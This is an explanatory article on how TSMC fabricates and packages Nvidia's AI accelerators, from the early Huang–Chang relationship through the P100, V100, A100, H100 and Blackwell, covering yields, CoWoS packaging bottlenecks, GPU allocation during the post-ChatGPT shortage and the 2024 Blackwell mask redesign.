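# TSMC as the manufacturer of Nvidia's AI chips, from the A100 to Blackwell

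## How Nvidia came to rely on TSMC, and how an AI chip is made (1990s to 2019)

Nvidia is an American company that designs processors, including the ones many AI developers use to train their most advanced models. It is a *fabless company*, which means it owns no chip factory and pays other companies to make its chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates Nvidia's AI processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. TSMC is the world's largest *foundry*, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

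Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia first sold GPUs for drawing video games, which requires repeating simple arithmetic over millions of pixels at once. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic in bulk, so gaming chips were a good starting point for AI chips. A data-center GPU packaged with its memory is usually called an *accelerator*.

Nvidia lists its manufacturing partners and suppliers in the *Business* section of its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. TSMC and Samsung produce its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung sell it memory. Hon Hai (the parent of the Foxconn brand), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the finished products. Nvidia says this arrangement lets it avoid the cost and risk of running factories and concentrate on design. Some of that risk returns when demand rises, because Nvidia may have to book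 supply early with deposits or orders it cannot cancel.

In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that Nvidia is really a software company, because it sends TSMC a file and others turn that file into hardware. Huang replied that Nvidia does "as much as necessary and as little as possible", and that the part it keeps is very hard. Both descriptions fit the facts. Nvidia's value lies in the design it sends, but that design is worth nothing until a factory has the capacity to manufacture it.

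### From design file to working accelerator

Nvidia and TSMC don't publish schedules for individual chips, so the durations here are rough industry figures. Design takes the longest, commonly two years or more. Nvidia's engineers describe the circuit in code, simulate it, and convert it into a geometric layout of every layer of the chip. Handing that layout to the foundry is called *tape-out*.

Technicians then turn the layout into *masks*, flat plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. A large processor needs several dozen masks, and a set takes weeks to make and costs millions of dollars. If engineers find a mistake afterwards, they need new masks and have to run the chip through the factory again, as happened with Nvidia's Blackwell chip in 2024.

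Fabrication starts with a *wafer*, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Machines lay down a thin film, coat it with light-sensitive material, project a mask's pattern onto the coating, and etch or treat whatever the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this for each layer. The whole sequence has many hundreds of steps and takes three to four months for an advanced processor. The industry calls each generation of this technology a *process node*. Node names such as "16 nm" once referred to a real dimension of the transistor, but now they are only labels.

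The projecting machine prints one rectangle on the wafer, shifts the wafer, and prints the next. The largest rectangle it can print is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. This *reticle limit* ("reticle" is another word for mask) caps the size of a *die*, the single piece of patterned silicon later cut from the wafer.

Before the cutting, probes touch every die on the wafer to find the ones that work. The working share is the *yield*. Large dies suffer here for a reason that a simple textbook model makes plain. If defects fall at random with density $D$ per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area $A$ has none is

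$$Y = e^{-AD}.$$

At a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, an illustrative figure rather than TSMC's, about 90% of one-square-centimetre dies, roughly the size of a phone processor, would have no defects. For dies of 8.15 square centimetres, the size of Nvidia's 2017 V100, the share would fall to 44%. A wafer also holds only about 60 dies that large. Designers recover much of the loss by including spare circuits. The V100 has 84 identical blocks of processing units, but Nvidia sold it with 80 switched on, so a defect in one block need not ruin the die.

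The next step is packaging. A processor that can do trillions of calculations a second sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, and an ordinary circuit board has room for only a few hundred data lines between processor and memory. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) provides thousands of short connections by stacking memory chips and placing them right beside the processor. Those connections are far too fine for a circuit board, so TSMC makes them using a process called *CoWoS* (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). In its original form, now labelled CoWoS-S, TSMC prepares a second silicon wafer that carries only wiring, bonds processor dies and HBM stacks onto it side by side, cuts it into units, and mounts each unit on a base that connects to the circuit board. This kind of work is called *advanced packaging*. It has its own production lines, so analysts count monthly capacity separately for CoWoS wafers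 and for the logic wafers that hold the processors.

Packaging and the final test add perhaps another one or two months. One bad joint at this stage can waste a good processor and all the memory beside it, so TSMC screens out faulty dies before bonding anything. Assemblers then mount the accelerators that pass the final test on boards and build the boards into servers.

### The foundry idea, and a letter to Hsinchu

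When Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, most chip companies ran their own factories, and those that made chips for others did it to fill idle production lines. Chang had seen another approach at Texas Instruments in the late 1950s, where a production line made transistors designed by IBM, as he told Huang in the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang* (2007). TSMC began with $220 million, of which 48% came from Taiwan's government, 27% from the Dutch company Philips, and the rest from about a dozen Taiwanese investors, most of whom, Chang said, invested under government pressure. Intel was also invited to invest but declined, according to Chang's memoir as reported in Reuters' *TSMC founder Morris Chang offered top job to Jensen Huang, memoir shows* (2024).

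TSMC's survival was uncertain for its first four years. It grew with the fabless companies of the early 1990s, which in Chang's view could not have started without a foundry to make their chips.

Nvidia, founded in 1993, was a late arrival, and accounts of how Huang and Chang met differ somewhat. Huang said in 2007, without giving a date, that he had once phoned TSMC's local office and that nobody called him back. In Acquired's podcast interview *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025), Chang recalled that a letter from Huang had reached him in Hsinchu ("I think it was 1997"). Huang wrote that Nvidia was small, had promising chips and needed a foundry, and that TSMC's San Jose office had not answered. This annoyed Chang, who had told his sales staff never to neglect small customers. He was due in California the following week and rang the number on the letterhead. Huang answered during a noisy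 argument and shouted at his staff to be quiet because Morris Chang was calling. They met a day or so later. Huang admitted that Nvidia was in financial trouble but predicted that his new chip would rescue it and make it a major TSMC customer, which to Chang meant orders of at least $50 million a year.

Other accounts give a different date or place. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Founder Morris Chang Once Considered Jensen Huang for CEO Role* (2024), which relays Taiwanese press reports, Huang made contact at the age of 32, which would mean 1995 or the first weeks of 1996. Chen (2025) reported in *GTC 2025* that Rick Tsai, who later ran TSMC, agrees on 1997 but says Huang travelled to TSMC's headquarters to see Chang. Tsai may be describing a different meeting, since Huang also remembers an early visit to Taiwan, when Chang gave him a brochure of company values instead of a sales presentation.

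The best supported year is 1997, which Huang gave in Chang's presence in 2007 and Chang arrived at independently in 2025. Both men also describe the unanswered approach to the local office. The letter and the shout across the office rest on Chang's memory, which is imperfect. When asked whether the chip was the RIVA 128, he doubted that it was "RIVA anything", but TSMC (2002) had stated in a press release that the partnership "started in 1998" with Nvidia's RIVA family, on a 0.35 micron (350 nm) process. The press release is the more reliable source on the start of production because it was issued four years after the event, while Chang was recalling it 27 years later.

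According to the memoir, TSMC sent two of its production staff in 1998 to help Nvidia, which was short-handed. Nvidia had shipped a million GPUs by the end of that year, ten million by the end of 1999, and two hundred million by December 2002. Chang recalled that Nvidia became one of TSMC's five largest customers within two or three years.

Nvidia stayed with TSMC partly because of how TSMC allocated its factory capacity. Some rival foundries of the 1990s sold customers a stake in a plant, and a customer that owned a fifth of the plant could expect a fifth of its output. Chang told the 2007 audience that such a deal would have held back Nvidia, which had been growing about fivefold in a year and would have outgrown its share within months. TSMC kept control of its capacity and shifted it to customers that were growing. It also ran its plants almost identically, so Huang could order the same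 chip from several at once. By 2007 Nvidia had bought well over $6 billion of wafers.

Chang did much of the forecasting himself. He would visit Huang, ask how many wafers Nvidia needed and write the number in a black book. According to Huang, one of these visits, on a Friday afternoon, turned out to be during Chang's honeymoon. Huang told the story at a friendly evening with Chang, his supplier, but he also joked that TSMC's capacity had held him back "maybe five times", four of them in the past week.

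Nvidia had a close but not exclusive relationship with TSMC, which announced that it would remain Nvidia's "primary foundry partner" (TSMC, 2003).

### The 40 nm dispute and the job offer

Problems with TSMC's 40 nm process nearly ended its relationship with Nvidia. TSMC began volume production at 40 nm in 2008, and by mid-2009 reports of poor yields were circulating, according to *40nm crisis*, a commentary in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. AMD, Nvidia's rival in graphics, depended on the same process.

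In the Acquired interview, Chang describes two separate problems. One was poor yield, which hurt every 40 nm customer, especially Nvidia, which was perhaps the largest. The other was a dispute over quality, which he did not describe in detail. TSMC's quality manager insisted that the company was not at fault, so Tsai, then chief executive, had offered Nvidia nothing. Huang had proposed arbitration. Chang, who was chairman at the time, became chief executive again in 2009. The immediate trigger was a round of layoffs that he opposed, but he estimates that the Nvidia dispute took up almost half of his first four or five weeks.

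Engineers were already working on the yields, so the remaining issue was, in Chang's words, "a matter of money". He settled on a figure that took into account the claims Nvidia's own customers were making against it, and invited himself to Huang's house for pizza and salad. Nobody discussed business at dinner. At eight o'clock the two men went to Huang's study, where Chang offered more than $100 million. He would not bargain, and he gave Huang 48 hours to accept before the matter went to an arbitrator. Huang accepted within that time.

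Chang set the payment himself, so his figure is more reliable than the "hundreds of millions" DIGITIMES gives. The description of the scene in the study also comes from him. DIGITIMES says the episode taught Nvidia to prefer proven processes to the newest ones. Nvidia's later choices are consistent with that, but the commentary quotes nobody at Nvidia confirming it.

Chang's next decisions at TSMC probably mattered more than the payment. He fixed research spending at 8% of revenue, in good years and bad, and raised capital spending from its long-standing level of $2–2.5 billion a year to almost $6 billion in 2010. The money went mainly into the next node, 28 nm. Several directors objected before the board meeting, and Chang admits he never convinced them. He told them that he was responsible for running the company and asked them to let him go ahead. At 28 nm, he says, TSMC was clearly ahead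 of every other foundry, though not yet of Intel. Customers that wanted the best process without owning a factory therefore had fewer manufacturers to choose from.

In 2013 Chang, then in his eighties and looking for a successor, asked Huang to run TSMC. He spent about ten minutes describing his hopes for the company, and Huang answered, "I already have a job." Chang asked again a few weeks later and got the same reply. This is the best-supported story about the pair, because both have told it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, from March 2026, Huang said "Story is true", and added that he had not dismissed the offer but felt that building Nvidia was his responsibility.

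In the same interview Huang said that after three decades and a vast amount of business the two companies "don't have a contract". He told Patel much the same a few weeks later, and called their dealings "rough justice", in which each side sometimes gets the better of a deal. Nvidia still has obligations, since its annual report describes non-cancellable orders and deposits for future capacity. Huang presumably means that no master agreement covers the individual orders. If so, Nvidia's priority for TSMC's capacity depends on its forecasts, its money and its standing with TSMC.

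### P100 and V100

Two data-center GPUs brought together the techniques that Nvidia's most powerful AI chips have used ever since. The P100 of 2016 was Nvidia's first GPU with HBM and its first packaged by TSMC with CoWoS. Its processor die is connected to four adjacent memory stacks by 4,096 data lines, compared with 256 or 384 on a good gaming card of the time. Each line carries a modest 1.4 billion bits a second, but together they carry about 0.72 terabytes a second.

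The V100 followed in 2017, made on a 12 nm process that TSMC tailored to Nvidia and named 12FFN, with the N standing for Nvidia. The V100 also introduced *tensor cores*, small units that only multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to this operation.

| | P100 (2016) | V100 (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 16 nm | 12 nm, tailored to Nvidia |
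| Die area | 610 mm² | 815 mm² |
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 21.1 billion |
| Transistors per mm² | about 25 million | about 26 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.72 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 21 trillion | 125 trillion |

The density row shows that a node's name can be a poor guide to transistor density. The V100's "12" process fit barely 3% more transistors into each square millimetre than the P100's "16". Nvidia got the extra transistors almost entirely by making the die a third larger, and the sixfold increase in arithmetic throughput came mostly from the tensor cores. The larger die also reduced the number that fit on a wafer, from about 89 for the P100 to about 63 for the V100 by the usual geometric estimate, before any losses to defects.

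None of this strained TSMC's packaging lines at the time. Huang told Patel that CoWoS and HBM were for years "rather specialty", products for a small market of supercomputers and research laboratories. In 2017, die size was the tighter constraint. At 815 square millimetres, the V100 already filled 95% of the reticle limit, so Nvidia's next data-center die could be at most about 5% larger. Beyond that, adding transistors would require a denser process or a second processor die in the same package.

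## The A100, the H100 and the shortage after ChatGPT (2020 to early 2024)

The V100 was already nearly as large as TSMC's machines could print, so Nvidia needed a denser process to add many more transistors. For the A100, announced in May 2020, it chose TSMC's N7, a 7 nm process that had been in volume production for about two years. According to NVIDIA (2020), the A100 has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, which is 2.6 times as many transistors as the V100 on a die just over 1% larger. The H100 followed in 2022 on a newer process called 4N. The table lists the launch versions of both chips, with Nvidia's preliminary speed figures for the H100.

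| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | N7 | 4N |
| Die area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Transistors | 54.2 billion | 80 billion |
| Transistors per mm² | about 66 million | about 98 million |
| Processing blocks switched on | 108 of 128 | 132 of 144 |
| Memory | 40 GB HBM2 | 80 GB HBM3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | about 3 TB/s |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | about 1,000 trillion |

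The H100 does 16-bit arithmetic about three times as fast as the A100, mostly because of its design. NVIDIA's architecture paper for the H100 attributes the gain to 22% more processing blocks, twice the work per block in each clock cycle, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. A new 8-bit number format doubles the speed again, to about six times the A100's, for calculations that can tolerate lower precision. The 4N process made room for the extra blocks and helped raise the clock speed.

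Nvidia switched off about 16% of the blocks on the A100, compared with 5% on the V100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* suggested that this reflected the yields on such a large die, and that Nvidia might be saving its best dies for later products. The second suggestion looks wrong, since the version of the A100 with twice the memory, released later in 2020, also had 108 blocks. With the H100, Nvidia could sell weaker dies in a slower plug-in card that uses only 114 of the 144 blocks.

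Spare blocks help only when a defect lands in one of the repeated blocks. If these filled half of the H100's die and the spares covered every defect there, the share of dies Nvidia could sell would rise from 44% to about 67% at the illustrative density used earlier, 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

The A100 and H100 packages both have room for six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but use five. *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* (Smith, 2022) describes the H100's sixth stack as real memory that Nvidia had disabled. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says the sixth position can hold a blank piece of silicon that keeps the package rigid. It is more plausible that Nvidia normally used a blank, because HBM is expensive and soon became scarce.

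### Why 4N is not N4, and what Samsung made

TSMC offers N4 to customers generally and tailored 4N to Nvidia, but both belong to its 5 nm family. Smith describes 4N as an updated N5 that uses less power at the same speed and packs transistors slightly more densely. TechInsights also calls the process custom in the title of *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Tensor Core GPU TSMC Custom NVIDIA 4N FinFET Process*. Nvidia has not published what TSMC changed. The "4" in either name does not indicate physical dimensions. TechInsights' *Nanometer Nonsense* reports that the first chip sold as N4, a MediaTek phone processor, measured the same critical dimensions as TSMC's 5 nm process.

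Dylan Patel and colleagues write that TSMC made the H100 at Fab 18 in Tainan, where the tailored process shared facilities with N5 and N4. When orders for phone and PC chips fell, TSMC therefore had room to make more H100s.

In 2020 Nvidia also used a second foundry, Samsung, which made that year's GeForce RTX 30 gaming chips on an 8 nm process. The largest of them held about 45 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with the A100's 66 million. Dividing its orders kept Nvidia's gaming chips from competing with the A100 for N7 wafers and gave the company an alternative when it bargained with TSMC. In 2022 Nvidia moved its gaming chips to TSMC's 4N process, where they competed with the H100 for wafers but not for packaging, because gaming cards use neither HBM nor CoWoS.

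### What an H100 die costs to make

Dies at the very edge of a 300 mm wafer are unusable. With a 3 mm margin all round, the usable diameter $d$ is 294 mm. For a die of area $A$ = 814 mm², the usual estimate of dies per wafer is

$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}} \approx 83.4 - 22.9 \approx 60.$$

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second takes off the incomplete dies around the rim.

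Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that a 5 nm wafer costs about $17,500 and that yields on advanced processes are typically 50–85%. If 65% of the H100 dies are good, a wafer produces 39 good dies at about $450 each. The cost per good die would be about $580 at a 50% yield and $340 at 85%.

Packaging and memory add much more to the cost. Epoch AI puts the manufacturing cost of an H200, which has the same processor die with more and newer memory, at about $3,480. Analysts at Raymond James estimated in January 2024 that Nvidia was selling the H100 for $25,000 to $30,000, so the die made up less than 2% of the price. At that margin, Nvidia could afford to pay suppliers much more for any step that was holding up deliveries.

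### Packaging as the bottleneck of 2023

Nvidia had the H100 in full production by September 2022, with the first systems due in October, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA*. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. By July 2023, Patel and colleagues reported, the H100 was sold out until the first quarter of 2024, and a lack of GPUs was keeping OpenAI from releasing models that handle images or accept longer texts. Many other buyers had no proven use for the chips. Chinese companies were stockpiling before US export rules tightened. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was supposedly ordering more than $1 billion of the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia had slowed to comply with those rules. Both versions used the same packaging lines as the originals.

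TSMC had enough wafer capacity during the shortage. Utilization at its N5 factories had fallen below 70% because demand for phones, PCs and ordinary servers was weak. Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before it could use them, and TSMC stored them nearly finished until the packaging lines had room. Patel and colleagues say Nvidia got a somewhat better price this way, in return for committing to buy the finished product later.

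A rough calculation suggests that H100s needed a much larger share of TSMC's packaging capacity than of its 5 nm wafer output. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to reach more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. At 39 good dies per wafer, 400,000 would take about 3,400 wafers a month. That is some 3% of the roughly 115,000 wafers of the 5 nm family that Epoch AI estimates TSMC shipped each month in early 2024. The silicon wiring layer in the package must hold the processor and six memory positions of about 11 by 11 mm each, so it covers at least 1,540 square millimetres. By the same formula, only about 27 such layers fit on a wafer, so 400,000 accelerators would need about 5,000 CoWoS wafers a month. TSMC could then process around 8,000 a month for all its customers, according to DigiTimes estimates relayed in Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*.

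TSMC gave the same explanation. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that it had no difficulty supplying wafers but that CoWoS capacity was "very tight" (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). In September its chairman, Mark Liu, told the newspaper Nikkei: "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity." He said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half (Shilov, *TSMC*, 2023). HBM was scarce too. SK Hynix was the only company shipping HBM3 in volume, and Patel and colleagues put its share of that market at more than 95%.

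### Why TSMC had not built more

For years CoWoS had served a small market. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reports Liu's statement that demand then suddenly tripled. Patel and colleagues quote Wei as saying that a customer had phoned in the previous two days to ask for a big increase in packaging capacity.

TSMC also had reasons for caution in July 2023. It expected revenue to fall by about 10% that year and was holding capital spending near the bottom of its planned range of $32–36 billion. AI processors brought in only about 6% of revenue. A Morgan Stanley analyst asked how TSMC could tell whether the demand was real when customers were booking capacity so aggressively. Liu answered that TSMC could not extrapolate a "short-term frenzy" or predict whether the demand would last through 2024. The analyst also recalled that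 packaging earned a lower margin than TSMC's other work. Wei replied that customers cared most about assurance of supply.

The caution was defensible on those numbers, but TSMC's forecast was far too low. It expected AI processors to make up a low-teens percentage of its revenue within five years. In January 2025 it reported that AI accelerators had already made up close to a mid-teens percentage of its 2024 revenue.

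Once TSMC decided to expand, equipment limited how fast it could do so. The specialized machines took three to six months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware, and engineers then had to install them and confirm that they worked. Floor space was less of a constraint at first. In June 2023 TSMC had opened a packaging plant in Zhunan with more cleanroom area than all its other packaging plants combined, though it was initially ready only for a different technique, which stacks chips vertically. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) reported that TSMC was also adding machines in Taichung. TSMC could also use idle phone-packaging lines for some of the steps. A further plant, costing nearly $2.9 billion, was not due until about 2027.

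Outside packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor offered similar techniques but had less reason to invest. According to analysts cited by Shilov, a packager that makes a mistake on an ordinary package loses one chip, but a mistake on one full of processors and HBM can cost it hundreds or thousands of dollars. The packagers' margins were too thin to cover many such losses.

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so every figure for it is an outside estimate. Epoch AI, drawing on industry reports, puts capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024. In mid-2023, DigiTimes had expected only 11,000 and about 20,000 for the same dates, and TSMC had spoken of doubling capacity in 2024. If the later estimates are right, TSMC raised its targets substantially once it saw orders holding up.

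### How TSMC divided its packaging capacity

In mid-2023, Nvidia and its rival AMD together took about 70–80% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, according to the DigiTimes estimates. Broadcom, which helps Google develop its AI chips, had about 10%, and some 20 other designers shared the rest. TrendForce (2024) put Nvidia alone at 40–50% in February 2024, and Epoch AI estimates about 53% for all of 2024. These sources all put Nvidia's share at roughly half, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they may draw on some of the same industry reports.

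Nvidia secured that share largely by committing money early. Its annual reports show about $4.9 billion in obligations to buy inventory and reserve manufacturing capacity as of January 2023, and $16.1 billion a year later. It had also prepaid suppliers about $5 billion by January 2024. These totals cover memory makers and other suppliers as well as TSMC. Such commitments are risky. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, Nvidia booked about $2.2 billion in charges for excess inventory and related commitments after demand for its chips fell short of its orders.

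Nvidia also looked outside TSMC. TrendForce's *Rumored AI Chip Demand Spurs Price Hikes at TSMC, UMC, ASE* (2023) relayed reports that Nvidia was willing to pay a premium for capacity elsewhere. Also according to these reports, UMC, a smaller Taiwanese foundry that makes silicon wiring layers for CoWoS, had raised its prices for rush orders and planned to double output. Huang's personal ties with TSMC probably helped too. *Nvidia billionaire Jensen Huang dines with TSMC execs in Taiwan* (Lee, 2024) reported that he had dinner in Taipei with Wei and Morris Chang in January 2024 to discuss the supply of AI chips.

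Smaller designers had an obvious grievance, since the customer with the most cash could reserve the most capacity and then earn more from it. On the July 2023 call, an analyst said that many TSMC customers were having to queue, and Wei answered that TSMC was working with all of them while it expanded. Huang also spoke publicly about expansion that January, saying that Nvidia and TSMC were both working hard to keep up with demand. The way TSMC divided its capacity fits its old policy of moving capacity towards growing customers. The louder accusations of favouritism were about how Nvidia treated its own customers.

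### How Nvidia divided its finished GPUs

Nvidia does not seem to have sold H100s to the highest bidder. It was charging an estimated $25,000 to $30,000 for each, while single units sold on eBay for more than $40,000. Such resale prices exaggerate the gap, but buyers clearly wanted more GPUs at Nvidia's price than it could deliver, so it had to choose among them. Larry Ellison, then Oracle's chairman, said that he and Elon Musk had taken Huang to dinner to plead for H100s, which he described as "an hour of sushi and begging".

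The market research firm Omdia estimated that in 2023 Meta and Microsoft each received about 150,000 H100s, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent about 50,000 each, and CoreWeave about 40,000. CoreWeave is a young company that began in cryptocurrency mining and now rents out GPUs. Its 2023 revenue was $229 million, compared with about $91 billion for Amazon's cloud business, but by Omdia's estimates it received four-fifths as many H100s as Amazon. Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave that year, and in August CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with H100s as part of the collateral, which helped it buy more.

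Most AI labs got their GPUs through these clouds, so a lab's supply depended on its cloud provider's place in the queue. OpenAI relied on Microsoft. Inflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia had also invested, planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s with CoreWeave.

Critics suspected that Nvidia was building up customers that would stay dependent on it. Unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, CoreWeave does not design its own AI chips. Jonathan Ross, head of the rival chip company Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2024 that buyers had to pay Nvidia a year in advance and feared their deliveries would slip if Nvidia learned they were talking to a competitor. Ross had an interest in saying so and named no customer. Nvidia disclosed in its annual report for the year to January 2024 that authorities in the European Union and China had asked about its GPU sales and its efforts to allocate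 supply.

Huang answered the charge on Nvidia's earnings call that February. He said the company tried to "allocate fairly" and to avoid sending GPUs to customers whose data centers were not ready for them. This approach makes sense in a shortage, because GPUs that cannot be installed sit idle. It could also explain much of CoreWeave's share, if CoreWeave prepared buildings and power faster than the large clouds. Amazon may have ordered fewer H100s because it had its own chips. Omdia's estimates therefore fit both favouritism and Huang's explanation. Outsiders cannot tell which is right without knowing who ordered what and when, and Nvidia has not published its order queue.

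In February 2024, UBS analysts estimated that the wait between ordering an H100 and receiving it had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months.

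## Blackwell: two dies in one package, and the shift from packaging to memory shortages (2024 to 2026)

Waits for the H100 were already getting shorter when Nvidia announced its successor, Blackwell, in March 2024. The new chip needed more of the same scarce packaging and memory than the H100 did.

The H100's die already filled 95% of the reticle limit, so Nvidia could hardly make it larger. A better process offered only modest help. The data-center versions of Blackwell use 4NP, a refinement of the H100's 4N process within TSMC's 5 nm family, and Nvidia moved to 3 nm only with the next generation, Rubin. For Blackwell, Nvidia therefore put two dies, each close to the reticle limit, into one package. According to Nvidia's announcement, reproduced by SemiWiki, the pair has 208 billion transistors and a connection that carries 10 terabytes a second. That is about three times the H100's memory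 bandwidth and fast enough for software to treat the two dies as a single GPU.

Each die has 104 billion transistors, 30% more than the H100 on roughly the same area. Most of the increase seems to come from the circuit design rather than the new process. On the older 4N process, the H100 has 98 million transistors per square millimetre, while Nvidia's largest Blackwell gaming chip has about 123 million. A data-center Blackwell die would have 130 million if it measured 800 square millimetres (Nvidia has not published the exact size).

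Two separate dies also waste less silicon than one die twice the size would, even if a machine could print one that large. At the illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of 800-square-millimetre dies would have no defects, compared with 20% of dies twice as large. TSMC can also test the dies first and pair only those that pass.

| | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) |
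|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 4N | 4NP | 4NP |
| Processor dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 208 billion |
| Memory stacks in use | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Memory | 80 GB HBM3 | 192 GB HBM3E | 288 GB HBM3E |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-L |

TechInsights took apart a B200 from a server and found two dies near the reticle limit and eight HBM3E stacks from SK Hynix (*NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, 2025). The B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, keeps the two-die design, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300*. Its extra memory comes from taller stacks, with 12 memory chips in each instead of eight.

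### How CoWoS-L joins the dies

If TSMC had packaged Blackwell with CoWoS-S, as it did the H100, a single sheet of silicon wiring would have had to hold two dies of about 800 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks of about 121 each. Even without gaps between them, these would have covered nearly 2,570 square millimetres, three times the reticle limit. TSMC had stretched CoWoS-S to about 3.5 times the limit for AMD's MI300 accelerator, which Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) treat as the practical maximum in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*. Large sheets are hard to make because thin silicon is brittle and TSMC has to print them in sections that line up with one another. Blackwell might have fitted, but CoWoS-S would have left little room for a larger successor.

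CoWoS-L replaces most of the silicon sheet with an organic material, similar to plastic, that carries copper wiring. This material is less likely to crack than silicon but cannot hold wiring as fine, so TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in it where the connections must be densest, especially beneath the seam between the two processor dies.

The bridges make the package harder to manufacture. TSMC has to place each one precisely, and the materials around it expand by different amounts as they warm. Silicon grows by about 2.6 parts per million per degree, while organic packaging materials commonly grow by 10 to 20. If a 50 mm package warmed by 200 °C during soldering and its layers were free to expand separately, the silicon would lengthen by about 0.03 mm and an organic layer by perhaps 0.15 mm. That difference is larger than the spacing between the joints under a die, which is a few hundredths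 of a millimetre. Because the layers are stuck together, the package tends to bend, which can break joints or keep them from forming.

TechInsights describes Blackwell as the first commercial product to use CoWoS-L. Patel and colleagues write that TSMC and Nvidia nevertheless aimed to increase output quickly to more than a million chips a quarter. While Nvidia still planned to launch in the second half of 2024, TrendForce warned in a forecast on the trade site I-Connect007 that testing the new packages would take time. It expected no significant volume before the fourth quarter.

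Analysts disagree about which method costs more. TrendForce called CoWoS-S the most expensive variant and CoWoS-L cost-effective. Epoch AI estimates that a CoWoS-L wafer costs $17,000 and a CoWoS-S wafer $12,000, which fits better with the extra steps that CoWoS-L needs.

### The 2024 delay

In early August 2024, the news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Blackwell by three months or more. Wong (2024), in *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*, relayed that Nvidia had told Microsoft that week about a delay to the most advanced models and that large shipments were unlikely before the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia would not discuss what it had told customers but said that production was "on track to ramp" later in the year.

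In an analysis published the next day, Patel and colleagues expected the problems to reduce volumes more than they delayed the first shipments. They described a fallback, the B200A, with one die and four memory stacks, which TSMC or outside companies such as Amkor could package with CoWoS-S. Nvidia seems to have lost interest in single-die versions, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly prioritizing dual-die Blackwell GPUs with CoWoS-L packaging* later warned that suppliers of CoWoS-S would lose business.

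Nvidia confirmed part of the story with its quarterly results on 28 August. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, wrote that the company had changed "the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield", so the change altered the die itself (The Next Platform, *Nvidia Says "Blackwell" GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*). *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall* (Oreskovic, 2024) quotes Huang as telling analysts that there were "no functional changes necessary". An analyst had asked specifically whether anything in the packaging had changed, and Huang's answer covered only the mask (Nvidia, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024). Kress also said that provisions for "low-yielding Blackwell material" had helped lower the company's profit margin that quarter.

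Some media reports had blamed TSMC and suggested the flaw was straining the partnership. Huang rejected this in Copenhagen in October, saying, "It was 100% Nvidia's fault" (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024, *Nvidia’s design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*). He said the chip worked but the flaw had kept yields low. According to TrendForce, he also called the reported tensions "fake news" and credited TSMC with helping Nvidia resume production "at an incredible pace".

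Nvidia has confirmed a design flaw, low yields and a new mask, but has not said what the flaw was. Patel and colleagues passed on rumours that the bridges, the top few wiring layers of the GPU die and the die's connections to the package all needed a redesign. They also pointed to packages warping as they heated up. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* also traced the problem to CoWoS-L and named warping as a key challenge. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* noted that nobody had officially confirmed the thermal explanation.

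A redesign of the top wiring layers would fit Nvidia's statement best. It would require new GPU masks without changing what the chip does, and it would affect how the die connects to the bridges. The bridges are separate pieces of silicon with their own masks, so Nvidia's statement leaves open whether they changed too. Huang's admission is more credible because he was telling customers and investors that his own company had made an expensive mistake, although he also had good reason to be generous to a supplier he depended on.

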